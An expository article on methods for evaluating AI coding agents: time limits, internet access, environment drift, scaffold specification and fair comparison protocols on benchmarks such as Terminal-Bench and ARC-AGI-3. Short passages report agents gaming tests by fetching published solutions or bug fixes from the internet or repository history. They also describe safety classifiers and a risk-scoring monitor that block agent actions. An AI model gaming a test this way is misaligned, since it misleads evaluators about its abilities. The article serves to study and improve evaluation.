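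Buchanan and colleagues tested how much the time limit affects comparisons between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with 28 repaired tasks. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed trials had run out of time. The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times as long.

At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2. The longer limits closed this gap and cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5.

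Terminus-2 mostly made GPT-5.4 slower, but in the standard results alone the model looked much less capable. Other large gaps between scaffolds may have the same cause, and an evaluator can check by counting how many of each scaffold's failures were timeouts. If the weaker scaffold mainly ran out of time, those trials need to be rerun with a longer limit before anyone draws conclusions about ability. A longer limit probably won't help a scaffold that mainly submitted wrong answers early.

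The original 20-point gap still matters to someone who needs the work done within the standard limit, and few users would wait 32 times as long. But it is a mistake to describe this difference in speed as a difference in what the agent can do.

More time does not always help. The smaller open models in the experiment left many tasks unsolved even at the longest limits. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared four ways of running models on reasoning problems, using 6,848 matched attempts for each way, and found that the slower ones were not consistently more accurate.

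How much a time limit matters depends on how often agents reach it. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unsuccessful runs ended at the 90-minute limit with the agent still working, so the benchmark partly ranks agents by speed. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, but the share was 5.7% for one scaffold and 0.3% for another.

The protocol also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials that Buchanan and colleagues analysed passed. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools for finding bugs, counts unfinished work as a failure in its comparison of time limits. Its clock stops while the agent is queued for the model or for computing power, so some delays unrelated to the agent don't count towards the limit.

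The simplest remedy is a generous limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. An evaluator can then calculate results for shorter limits from the same runs by counting any attempt that finished after the shorter limit as a failure. *AlphaDiana* did this for 17 shorter limits. The method assumes that agents would have worked the same way with less time, which is doubtful if the prompt states the deadline.

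Competitors should not choose their own limits. In September 2025, the start-up OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have topped the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but it had allowed its agent 30 minutes for every task when most had a limit of five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the organisers withheld the score until the company reran the test with the correct limits, under which its agent still came first.

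### A minimum for every task

Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set their tasks' limits on time, memory and processors according to their own use. Some limits were so tight that even a correct solution could fail. To repair them, Buchanan and colleagues required each limit to be at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution and the verifier (the code that checks the result) need to run reliably. For example, if the known solution takes 20 minutes and 4 GB of memory, the task must allow at least 30 minutes and 6 GB.

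This rule is easy to apply because it only requires running an existing solution. Finding the best limits for each task would take many runs with many agents, and someone would still have to decide how difficult the task should be.

But an agent has to find the answer by exploring, making mistakes and rerunning tests, which can take much longer than running a known solution. The rule shows that a task is possible, but it doesn't guarantee a capable agent enough time to do it. Timeouts caused more than half of the failures even after the researchers had applied the rule.

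Some benchmarks need to specify the processor too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) measures how much agents can speed up programs, so the same program could get a different grade on a different processor. The benchmark specifies the exact processor model, the memory and the eight-hour time limit. It excludes runs interrupted by outside failures but keeps those in which the agent used too much memory. That distinction is sensible, but it is less clear when runs are killed at a very tight memory limit, because the evaluator is then partly responsible for the crash.

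### With or without the internet

Agents mostly use the internet to install packages, but they can also use it to find the answers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found agents doing this when it reviewed its own tests in late 2025. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the project that already included the bug fix. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found published solutions three times and o3 once.

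These cases were too rare to change the scores much, but the centre tightened its rules. It now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents may install packages and visit approved sites. During the review, the centre also learned that other evaluators had been running SWE-bench Verified offline all along. It found this in their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setting to use.

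Terminal-Bench's developers made the opposite choice for version 3.0. They think agents show their abilities best with all their usual tools, so they allow internet access but tell agents not to look for solutions. They had already added a judge model to the version 2.0 leaderboard to read every successful trial. A trial that used a solution from the internet scores zero, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*.

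Disconnecting the internet doesn't remove answers that are already inside the container. Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's later history, which contained the actual fix. Deleting that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%. Most of the other closed models lost about a percentage point or less, apparently because they seldom searched that history.

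### Environments that change by themselves

Internet access also makes a benchmark's tasks change over time, which is called drift. Packages get new versions, websites change, and online services alter their interfaces, so drift can happen even if the benchmark's maintainers do nothing. The containers in Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from fixed images, but agents and tests still downloaded files from the internet. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team reported that outside changes had affected nine tasks. In a later paper, Buchanan and colleagues counted twelve.

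Drift often makes a task harder or impossible, but it can also make one too easy. In the overfull-hbox task, a broken installation left the verifier with nothing to compare the agent's work against, so it accepted wrong results. After the repair, the average success rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Maintainers can detect much of this by regularly rerunning the known correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues rely on this check because the cheaper AI models they used as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. However, the check misses changes that block only a different but equally valid approach, because the known solution still passes.

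The most thorough protection is to freeze everything by storing copies of the packages and websites and running the test offline. Buchanan and colleagues removed outside dependencies where they could and fixed their versions where they couldn't. Freezing makes results easier to reproduce but the test less realistic. Real programmers work with current packages and look things up, and a test on a stored copy of a website can't measure whether an agent copes when the site changes.

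Whether to use a frozen environment or the live web depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators can block outside searches on websites they host themselves, whereas on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. It recommends dating the tasks and answers in live-web tests. A frozen environment suits comparisons over several years. Scores from a live environment may not be comparable from month to month, so an evaluator who tests a new model should also rerun an older one in the same week. If the older model's score has changed by more than chance would explain, the environment may have drifted.

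## Can a scaffold be specified completely?

A scaffold can be hard to copy exactly, because evaluators often publish much less than its code, and the code may depend on services they don't control. The table lists four ways to specify a scaffold, from loosest to tightest.

| What the evaluator publishes | What it fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph | The general design | Almost every detail of the implementation |
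| A configuration file | The settings that the program exposes, often including prompts | The program that reads the file, and its defaults |
| A source commit (one exact saved version of the code) | The scaffold's own code | The libraries and system programs installed with it |
| A container image with its digest | Every file in the container | Hosted models, remote settings, live services and chance |

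A one-paragraph description of an evaluation set-up can leave out so much that nobody can explain a large difference in scores. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on a benchmark called AutomationBench, while Meta's table gave the same model 50.3%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, suspects differences in the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the tools, the budgets or the scoring. The companies published too little about their set-ups for readers to tell which of these explains the gap.

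A configuration file doesn't completely specify a scaffold, because the text sent to the model also depends on the program that reads the file. EvalScope's documentation page *swe bench verified mini agentic* describes an evaluation framework that runs its own loop, modelled on mini-SWE-agent's configuration, and lets the user choose how the model formats its actions. Two people can therefore both report using "mini-SWE-agent's configuration" after sending the model different text.

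If a protocol gives the scaffold's source commit, the remaining differences come from the other software the evaluator installs. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, provides instructions for building its image, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the image's digest will vary between builds. None of the eight agent papers they audited gave a digest. Small mismatches between installed programs can also make the grader crash. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed.

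### "A shell tool, 100 steps, summarise when full"

Suppose a paper describes its scaffold in those words. Like anyone building an agent loop, a programmer who wants to rebuild it has to choose the time limits, the error messages and the length at which the history counts as full. The description also leaves open:

- whether a step is one reply from the model or one command, and what happens if the model asks for several commands at once
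- whether each command starts in a fresh shell, as in mini-SWE-agent, or carries on from the last one
- how much of a long output the model sees, and which part
- which model summarises the history, and with what prompt
- whether the model knows how many steps remain, and whether it gets a last turn to hand in its work

Even the wording of the notice that output has been shortened may affect what the model does next. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 agent attempts, 367 of which contained at least one shortened output. Most of the notices included advice, such as to search for something narrower. The agent narrowed its next request after 76.9% of the notices with advice and 44.0% of those without it. Only 50 notices had no advice, and they may have appeared in different situations, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

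Some evaluators publish this text. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, prints the fixed messages its scaffold inserts. These include a reply sent when the model requests an unknown tool, and a reminder sent, at most twice, after the model reaches its output limit without using a tool.

"Summarise when full" is just as vague. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open coding scaffolds and found seven ways of handling a full context. OpenCode first removes old tool outputs, keeping roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of them, and then asks a model for a summary. That model may be cheaper than the one doing the task. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks the model after summarising whether the summary lost anything important. Cline, another coding agent, lets the model decide when to summarise.

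### Products that update themselves

An evaluator can specify a scaffold completely by publishing its code, if the code is available and doesn't change. Commercial coding agents often meet neither condition. According to Anthropic's documentation, a standard installation of Claude Code checks for updates at startup and while running, installs them in the background, and uses them the next time it starts. If an evaluation restarts the program for each item, later items may run on a newer version. Users can turn updates off. They can also choose a "stable" channel, but this still updates, to a version that Anthropic describes as typically about a week old.

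Fixing the version of Claude Code doesn't fully specify the scaffold, because Claude Code also fetches feature flags, which are switches that Anthropic sets on its own server. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists a setting, added on 6 November, that stops the fetching and leaves every flag at its built-in default. This makes runs more repeatable, but it can produce a different agent from the one customers use. In "auto mode", for example, a server check normally helps decide which actions the agent may take. With fetching off, Claude Code now asks the user about actions the server can't check, or refuses them.

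Outsiders can't read the program's source code either. Rombaut left Claude Code out of the study because Anthropic distributes it in compiled form. Piebald (2026), a software team, maintains a public list of Claude Code's prompts, with a record of changes across 216 versions. The list had grown to 515 prompts by June 2026. Such a list can show when a prompt's wording changed, but not all the code that decides when to send the prompt.

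Even an open scaffold's behaviour can change during a session. Codex rebuilds its list of tools before every call to the model so that it can include tools from newly connected servers. A list recorded at the start may be out of date by the tenth step. The safest record is the full text of every request the scaffold sent, which shows what the model received even if nobody can tell why the scaffold sent it.

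### What updates have done

In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code made it worse for some users, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
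- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems at first. An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the bug, since agents in a benchmark rarely sit idle for an hour. A message-queuing experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed that it lowered performance.

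In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one open model on their own server with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold. They tested each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend.

Part of that range is chance. Two runs of the same release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, two attempts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.0615. With 100 trials per release, the standard deviation of a release's score is then

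√(0.0615 / 100) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. Thirty-five equally good releases would typically span about 10 points from best to worst. The observed 16 points suggest that some releases really did differ, but the comparison between any two neighbouring releases is weak. Ben Sghaier and colleagues are more confident, and attribute the fluctuations to the releases rather than to chance.

The change in token use is clearer. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool output is presented to the model, and both changes passed the project's automated checks. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, while the latest used nearly 668,000.

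Such changes are frequent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open scaffolds. "We used Codex" therefore doesn't identify the version, and adding the month isn't precise enough either.

### Other models inside the scaffold

A scaffold may call models other than the one under test. Ten of Rombaut's 13 scaffolds could, usually to save money on simple work. Codex also has a separate model that scores the risk of the agent's actions from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. If OpenAI replaced that model, the same agent might be able to do different things, even with its main model and code unchanged.

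A helper model can also raise the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite figures from Morph in which adding WarpGrep, a search agent, raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who names only the main model gives it credit for the helper's work. Live web search creates a similar problem, and the search company can also change its index and ranking at any time.

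Providers sometimes substitute another model during a task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. By default, when Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. The researchers kept this default because customers get it too.

Scaffolds also handled refusals differently. Codex reconnected after a refusal cut off the reply, and 25 of 43 flagged attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol still finished. With Claude Code, every refusal ended the attempt. The effect on scores was small, at most 2.2 points for any model in the unrestricted setting, but it could be larger on a benchmark with more security tasks.

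Simulated users are also models inside the test, such as the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench. The task is harder if the customer waits for the agent to ask for an order number instead of giving it at once. The customer's model, prompt and temperature therefore need to be specified as precisely as the agent's. Replaying old customer messages doesn't remove this need, because a new agent may ask something that the old one never did.

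Some scaffolds let the model start helper agents. Codex gives the model tools to start a helper, send it instructions and collect its work, and limits how many levels deep helpers can start further helpers. The evaluator can specify these rules, but can't say in advance how many helpers a run will use. The defaults also change. Since 3 November 2026, a Claude Code helper that runs on a different model from the main agent has used that model's own effort level instead of the session's. Three days later, Anthropic changed what the main agent reads after safeguards stop a helper. The main agent should now retry with a narrower request or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself.

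### Memory and code that depends on the model

If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its score can depend on the order of the tasks. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write lasting instructions for itself, and Codex extracts memories from past sessions in the background. A lesson from an early item may then help with a later one, which can't happen if all the items run at once. Trials run in sequence this way are not independent, so the usual formulas for chance variation don't apply.

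How much this matters is uncertain. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found little difference between giving Claude Code only the skills (reusable instructions) that each task called for and giving it a whole accumulated collection. With the larger collection, the pass rate went from 29.3% to 30.2% on one group of tasks and stayed at 13.2% on another. Other kinds of memory might matter more. The simplest rule is to erase all of the agent's saved data before each item. If the evaluator wants to measure learning across tasks, the protocol has to fix the task order and the memory's starting contents.

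The same code can also give two models different prompts or settings. In the April report, Anthropic said that Claude Code now defaulted to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for all other models, and that it would apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Aider, an open coding tool, chooses its file-editing format based on the model. Developers may also remove such adjustments when a new model arrives. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompts before and after a major update and concluded that Anthropic had probably dropped some instructions because the newer model no longer needed them. The evaluator therefore has to say whether "the same scaffold for every model" means the same program or the same prompts and settings.

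### Why a complete specification may not be enough

Even if an evaluator records all of this correctly, a later team may be unable to repeat the run because some of the services no longer exist. For example, Anthropic scheduled its faster service for Opus 4.8 for removal on 30 November 2026, after which requests for it return an error.

Chance makes exact repetition unlikely even if every service survives. Suppose that at each step there is a probability *q* that two runs, identical so far, take meaningfully different actions. The probability that they still match after *n* steps is

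(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is 2%, this is 82% after 10 steps and 13% after 100. The final results agree much more often than that, because many different paths lead to a correct solution.

Small faults in a scaffold compound over long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. If a small change to an error message raises that chance to 1.5%, the success rate falls to 22%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but a detail too minor for a paper to describe could still change a score on long tasks.

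A good copy of a scaffold should therefore reproduce the success rate and typical cost over many trials, but it can't be expected to reproduce each attempt. There are four main ways to deal with what a specification leaves out.

### Freeze everything

An evaluator can publish the whole container image and never change it. This preserves even the decisions nobody noticed making. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of one software task with seven scaffolds, similarly archived its test program, checking code and complete results, because earlier studies had described their conditions too loosely for anyone to reproduce them. Davidovich and colleagues fixed the version of each scaffold, the digest of the benchmark, and the exact version of every supporting library.

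A frozen scaffold eventually can't run new models. Davidovich and colleagues had frozen Claude Code at version 2.1.206 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. That version didn't recognise the new model's name, so every request failed. They ran Opus 5 with version 2.1.220 and left the other Claude models on the old version because rerunning them all would have been expensive. This compromise was reasonable and documented, but the comparison between Opus 5 and the older models also includes the effect of any scaffold changes across those 14 version numbers. Rerunning one older model on the new version would have given some idea of that effect.

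Freezing also can't preserve the hosted parts of a scaffold. Davidovich and colleagues could record the model names they sent to OpenRouter, but not a version of OpenRouter. A frozen commercial agent, like a frozen environment, gradually becomes less realistic as it stops resembling the product people use.

### Use a very small scaffold

A short scaffold leaves fewer decisions to record, and other people can read all of it. SWE-bench uses one, mini-SWE-agent, to compare models on its leaderboard. Vals AI, a company that tests models, likewise gives them only a command line, so that the result depends mainly on the model.

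On coding tasks, using a small scaffold seems to reduce performance little, if at all. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding tasks with mini-SWE-agent and three larger scaffolds. None of the larger scaffolds raised any model's pass rate, but with only one attempt per chain, the test could have missed moderate gains. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke existing features more often with all three larger scaffolds than with mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes a scaffold of about 90 lines and conjectures that it would match mini-SWE-agent's scores.

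A small scaffold still needs a version number. SWE-bench warns that results from mini-SWE-agent's 1.x and 2.x releases are not necessarily comparable. The 1.x releases searched the model's text for a command and set the temperature to 0 where possible. The 2.x releases use the model's built-in tool-call format and leave the temperature unset.

Simplifying the scaffold also changes what the test measures. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a data-collection benchmark whose original scaffold automatically retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those steps to the model and checked its records against the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

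The thin scaffold revealed differences that the thick one had hidden, but it also required each model to write out the whole set of records again. Some of the weakest models may have made sensible decisions and then failed to copy the records correctly. An evaluator who chooses a thin scaffold has to check that the extra work it leaves to the model is part of the ability being tested.

### Define the scaffold by its behaviour

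A specification can also consist of tests that any scaffold must pass. The evaluator replaces the model with a script that always gives the same replies, and checks what the scaffold sends back. The script might ask for two commands at once, misspell a tool's name, print a million characters, start a command that never ends, or fill the context. Because the replies are fixed, any change in what the scaffold sends back comes from the scaffold or its environment.

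Defining a scaffold by tests of its behaviour would suit closed products, since the tester needs only the requests and responses. It would also let different teams write interchangeable scaffolds. Evaluators already use such tests for single features. Davidovich and colleagues, who tested agents under security restrictions, checked before each run that every restriction worked, and stopped the run if one didn't. Few evaluators, if any, seem to have defined a whole scaffold this way.

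Behavioural tests cover only what their writers thought of. Anthropic's memory bug passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests because it appeared only after an hour of idleness. Tests also can't make an existing product meet a requirement that the product has no way to enforce. *Built on Broken Assumptions* limited the total time agents could spend on tools, but the larger scaffolds couldn't apply that limit, so the study limited their time per call instead. Behavioural tests are probably best used alongside a fixed version of the code, and run after every update to detect problems.

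### Sample several scaffolds

An evaluator can instead accept that no single scaffold is right, test each model with several, and report how much the results vary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider either this approach or one fixed scaffold for all models acceptable, but note that a ranking from one scaffold holds only for that scaffold. If a result holds across scaffolds, it is unlikely to come from an unrecorded detail in one of them.

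Each added scaffold makes the evaluation more expensive and needs its own version and record. The choice of scaffolds also affects the results, and there is no agreed way to sample them. Three popular coding products may work in similar ways, and an evaluator can widen the spread of results at will by adding a badly suited fourth.

An average over scaffolds can be positively misleading. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 with both Codex and Grok Build, the coding scaffold from Grok's developer xAI. Without security restrictions, the success rates were:

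| Model | Codex | Grok Build |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 34.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 76.8% | 82.0% |

Luna's average of 53.2% describes neither system, so the individual scores are much more useful. A drop as large as Luna's is a reason to check the transcripts for a compatibility fault before drawing conclusions about the model. The spread of scores helps most with general claims about what a model can do. A company choosing between two coding agents should instead test those two products, at the versions it plans to install.

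## Should every model be tested under the same protocol or under its own best one?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve every game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

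### Two set-ups and two questions

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explained the two set-ups in September, when the foundation tested the previous version of the model.

The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but must decide what notes to keep for later moves. This shows how models compare under identical conditions.

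The second set-up, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation. This set-up measures how well a model plays when its context is managed in the way its developer designed.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra under both at six levels of reasoning effort.

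| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored higher at the lowest effort level with the adapter than at the highest level without it. With the adapter, it also cost less at every level. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores mean little.

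The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, draws too strong a conclusion from this gap. The adapter and the newer model both made a big difference. OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% on the public games. Those games are somewhat harder than the ones behind Astra's scores, but that is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference.

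Comparing scores from different set-ups can also give the model too much credit. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. The first score comes from the standard set-up and the second from the adapter. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, so the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, assuming that set-up did not change between July and September.

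### The case for one common protocol

Under a common protocol, as in a controlled experiment, only the model or chance can explain a difference in scores. It also keeps engineers' skill out of the comparison. The official leaderboard at first allowed no custom scaffolds because, The Decoder reports, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the task. In one of the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are not much evidence, but they show how a score can come from what the engineers knew about the test.

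A common protocol also lets an outsider test a new model on the day of its release, without learning the model's quirks or asking its developer for help.

### The case for tailoring

Tailoring matters most when someone wants to use a low score to show that a model can't do something. Write *f*(*m*, *h*) for the average score of model *m* under protocol *h*. What the model can do is its score under the best possible protocol, and an evaluator who tries *k* protocols only learns that

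max(*f*(*m*, *h*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*(*m*, *h<sub>k</sub>*)) ≤ max<sub>*h*</sub> *f*(*m*, *h*).

Barring chance or cheating, a high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score might only mean that the evaluator hasn't found the right protocol. With a single common protocol, *k* is 1.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how misleading that can be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the set-up in the official runs discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI benefits from higher scores,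 but ARC Prize's own results with Astra make the effect believable.

If the games had been a test of breaking into computer networks, an official score of 7.8% might have reassured a regulator, even though anyone using the settings in OpenAI's ordinary products would have got far more out of the model. To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator has to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone else may try harder.

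### Testing the product as sold

A buyer instead wants to know how well the product will work in ordinary use. That means testing it with the vendor's own scaffold, with the safeguards on and without weeks of prompt tuning.

A buyer doesn't need to know whether a good result comes from the model or from a scaffold that suits it. In statistical terms, Hardy and colleagues treat a good fit between model and scaffold as signal when the aim is to choose a complete system, but as error when the aim is to rank models independently of their scaffolds.

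OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, because these best match real use. This is good advice for someone who will use those products, but a common protocol may be the more realistic test for a developer who plans to run several companies' models through one home-made scaffold.

The adapter gives the model no extra tools, so it isn't the complete product either. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a maze solver, added combat rules, and then modelled the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. It points out that the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the comparison with people no longer holds.

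### Is a common scaffold neutral?

One objection to a common protocol is that it may suit some developers' models better than others'. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that any standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with the properties of particular models. When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

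In the autumn results, the standard set-up seems to lower some models' scores much more than others'. Faisal reports the standard scores below, and the higher ones come from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't specify the set-up, but Claude's 97.7% presumably comes from an adapter as well.

| Model | Standard | With adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
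| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude leads Astra by 11 points under the standard set-up and trails it by 2 when each model has its developer's memory features. The 2-point gap is too small to mean much in single runs so close to the maximum. More importantly, all three models practically solve the games with those features, while the standard set-up spreads them over 31 points. Much of that spread must reflect how well each model copes without its usual memory. OpenAI, which made the complaint, was not the developer whose model lost the most under the standard set-up.

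ARC Prize reasonably replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, so a model that needs special memory features has a shortcoming worth measuring. But the standard score then measures something more specific than the model's ability to learn new games, and readers need to know this.

### Does tailoring reward the biggest effort?

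The main objection to tailoring the protocol to each model is that it ends up comparing engineering budgets instead of models. The ARC competition, in which teams enter whole systems, shows how much work can go into one score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of moves, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts.

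Frieder also compressed the model, rewrote parts of the software that served it, and trained a second model to speed up text generation. After six hours, one entry switched to weights that had been trained further. By then the protocol was no longer clearly tailored to the model, because the model was also changing to suit the task. Frieder credits the combination of many choices rather than any single one, so the result, though impressive, is a poor guide to how this model compares with one that received less work.

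Noqta, a technology site, reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, would prohibit scaffolds custom-made to solve the benchmark but permit general settings available to all of an interface's users, with settings and cost reported. This rule would exclude the hand-crafted scaffold that failed on an unfamiliar game and allow retained reasoning. It seems the best rule available, but developers decide what their own interfaces contain, and one could add a feature for everyone mainly because it helps on a famous test.

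### Testing every combination

Testing every model in every scaffold would show the effects of both, but it is expensive. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 in total, and they cover one model in two set-ups with no repeats. Testing ten models at the same cost per model would take about $3.6 million.

Some combinations of model and adapter in the grid can't be tested at any budget. A provider's adapter uses features that only its own models have, so nobody can find out how Gemini would do with OpenAI's. ARC Prize therefore publishes only part of the grid, which consists of every model's result under the same standard conditions and each model's result with its own adapter. This is enough to compare models under the standard conditions and to see how much each gains from its adapter, but it can't show whether one company's adapter is better than another's.

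Someone who wants a general ranking of models may do better to spend the money on a wider range of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

### Does comparable grading settle it?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading must be the same for all models, while generation may vary with the purpose of the evaluation. This looks like a way to divide the problem. The network allows different prompts because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

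ARC Prize's two set-ups fit this distinction well, although the network's guidance doesn't formally cover agents. Both use the same games and scoring formula, and they differ only in how the model generates its moves. By the network's reasoning, both of Astra's scores are legitimate.

But the distinction doesn't determine how much adapting each model should get. Take two models, A and B, that are equally good. For each, the reasonable configurations of prompts and settings have true scores that are normally distributed, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. An evaluator tries one configuration for B and 20 for A, and keeps the best. If the evaluator can identify the best configuration accurately, B's expected score is 60%. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so A's expected score is

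60 + 1.87 × 4 ≈ 67.5%.

A appears to be 7.5 points better, even though the grading is identical. With five tries, A would have scored 64.7% on average, and with 100 tries, 70%. Testing the chosen configuration on fresh items, as the network advises, would remove any part of a lead that came from lucky draws. This lead would remain because the chosen configuration does suit A better than the average one, and the evaluator never looked for the configuration that suits B best.

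One remedy is to give each model the same effort, but effort can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results. A limit of $20,000 per run would have cut off all six standard runs in ARC Prize's table but only two of the six adapter runs. (ARC Prize's own policy limits runs to $10,000, and all of these runs exceeded that.) Giving each model the same number of tries would also be somewhat unfair, since a developer who knows a model well will probably find a good configuration sooner than an outsider.

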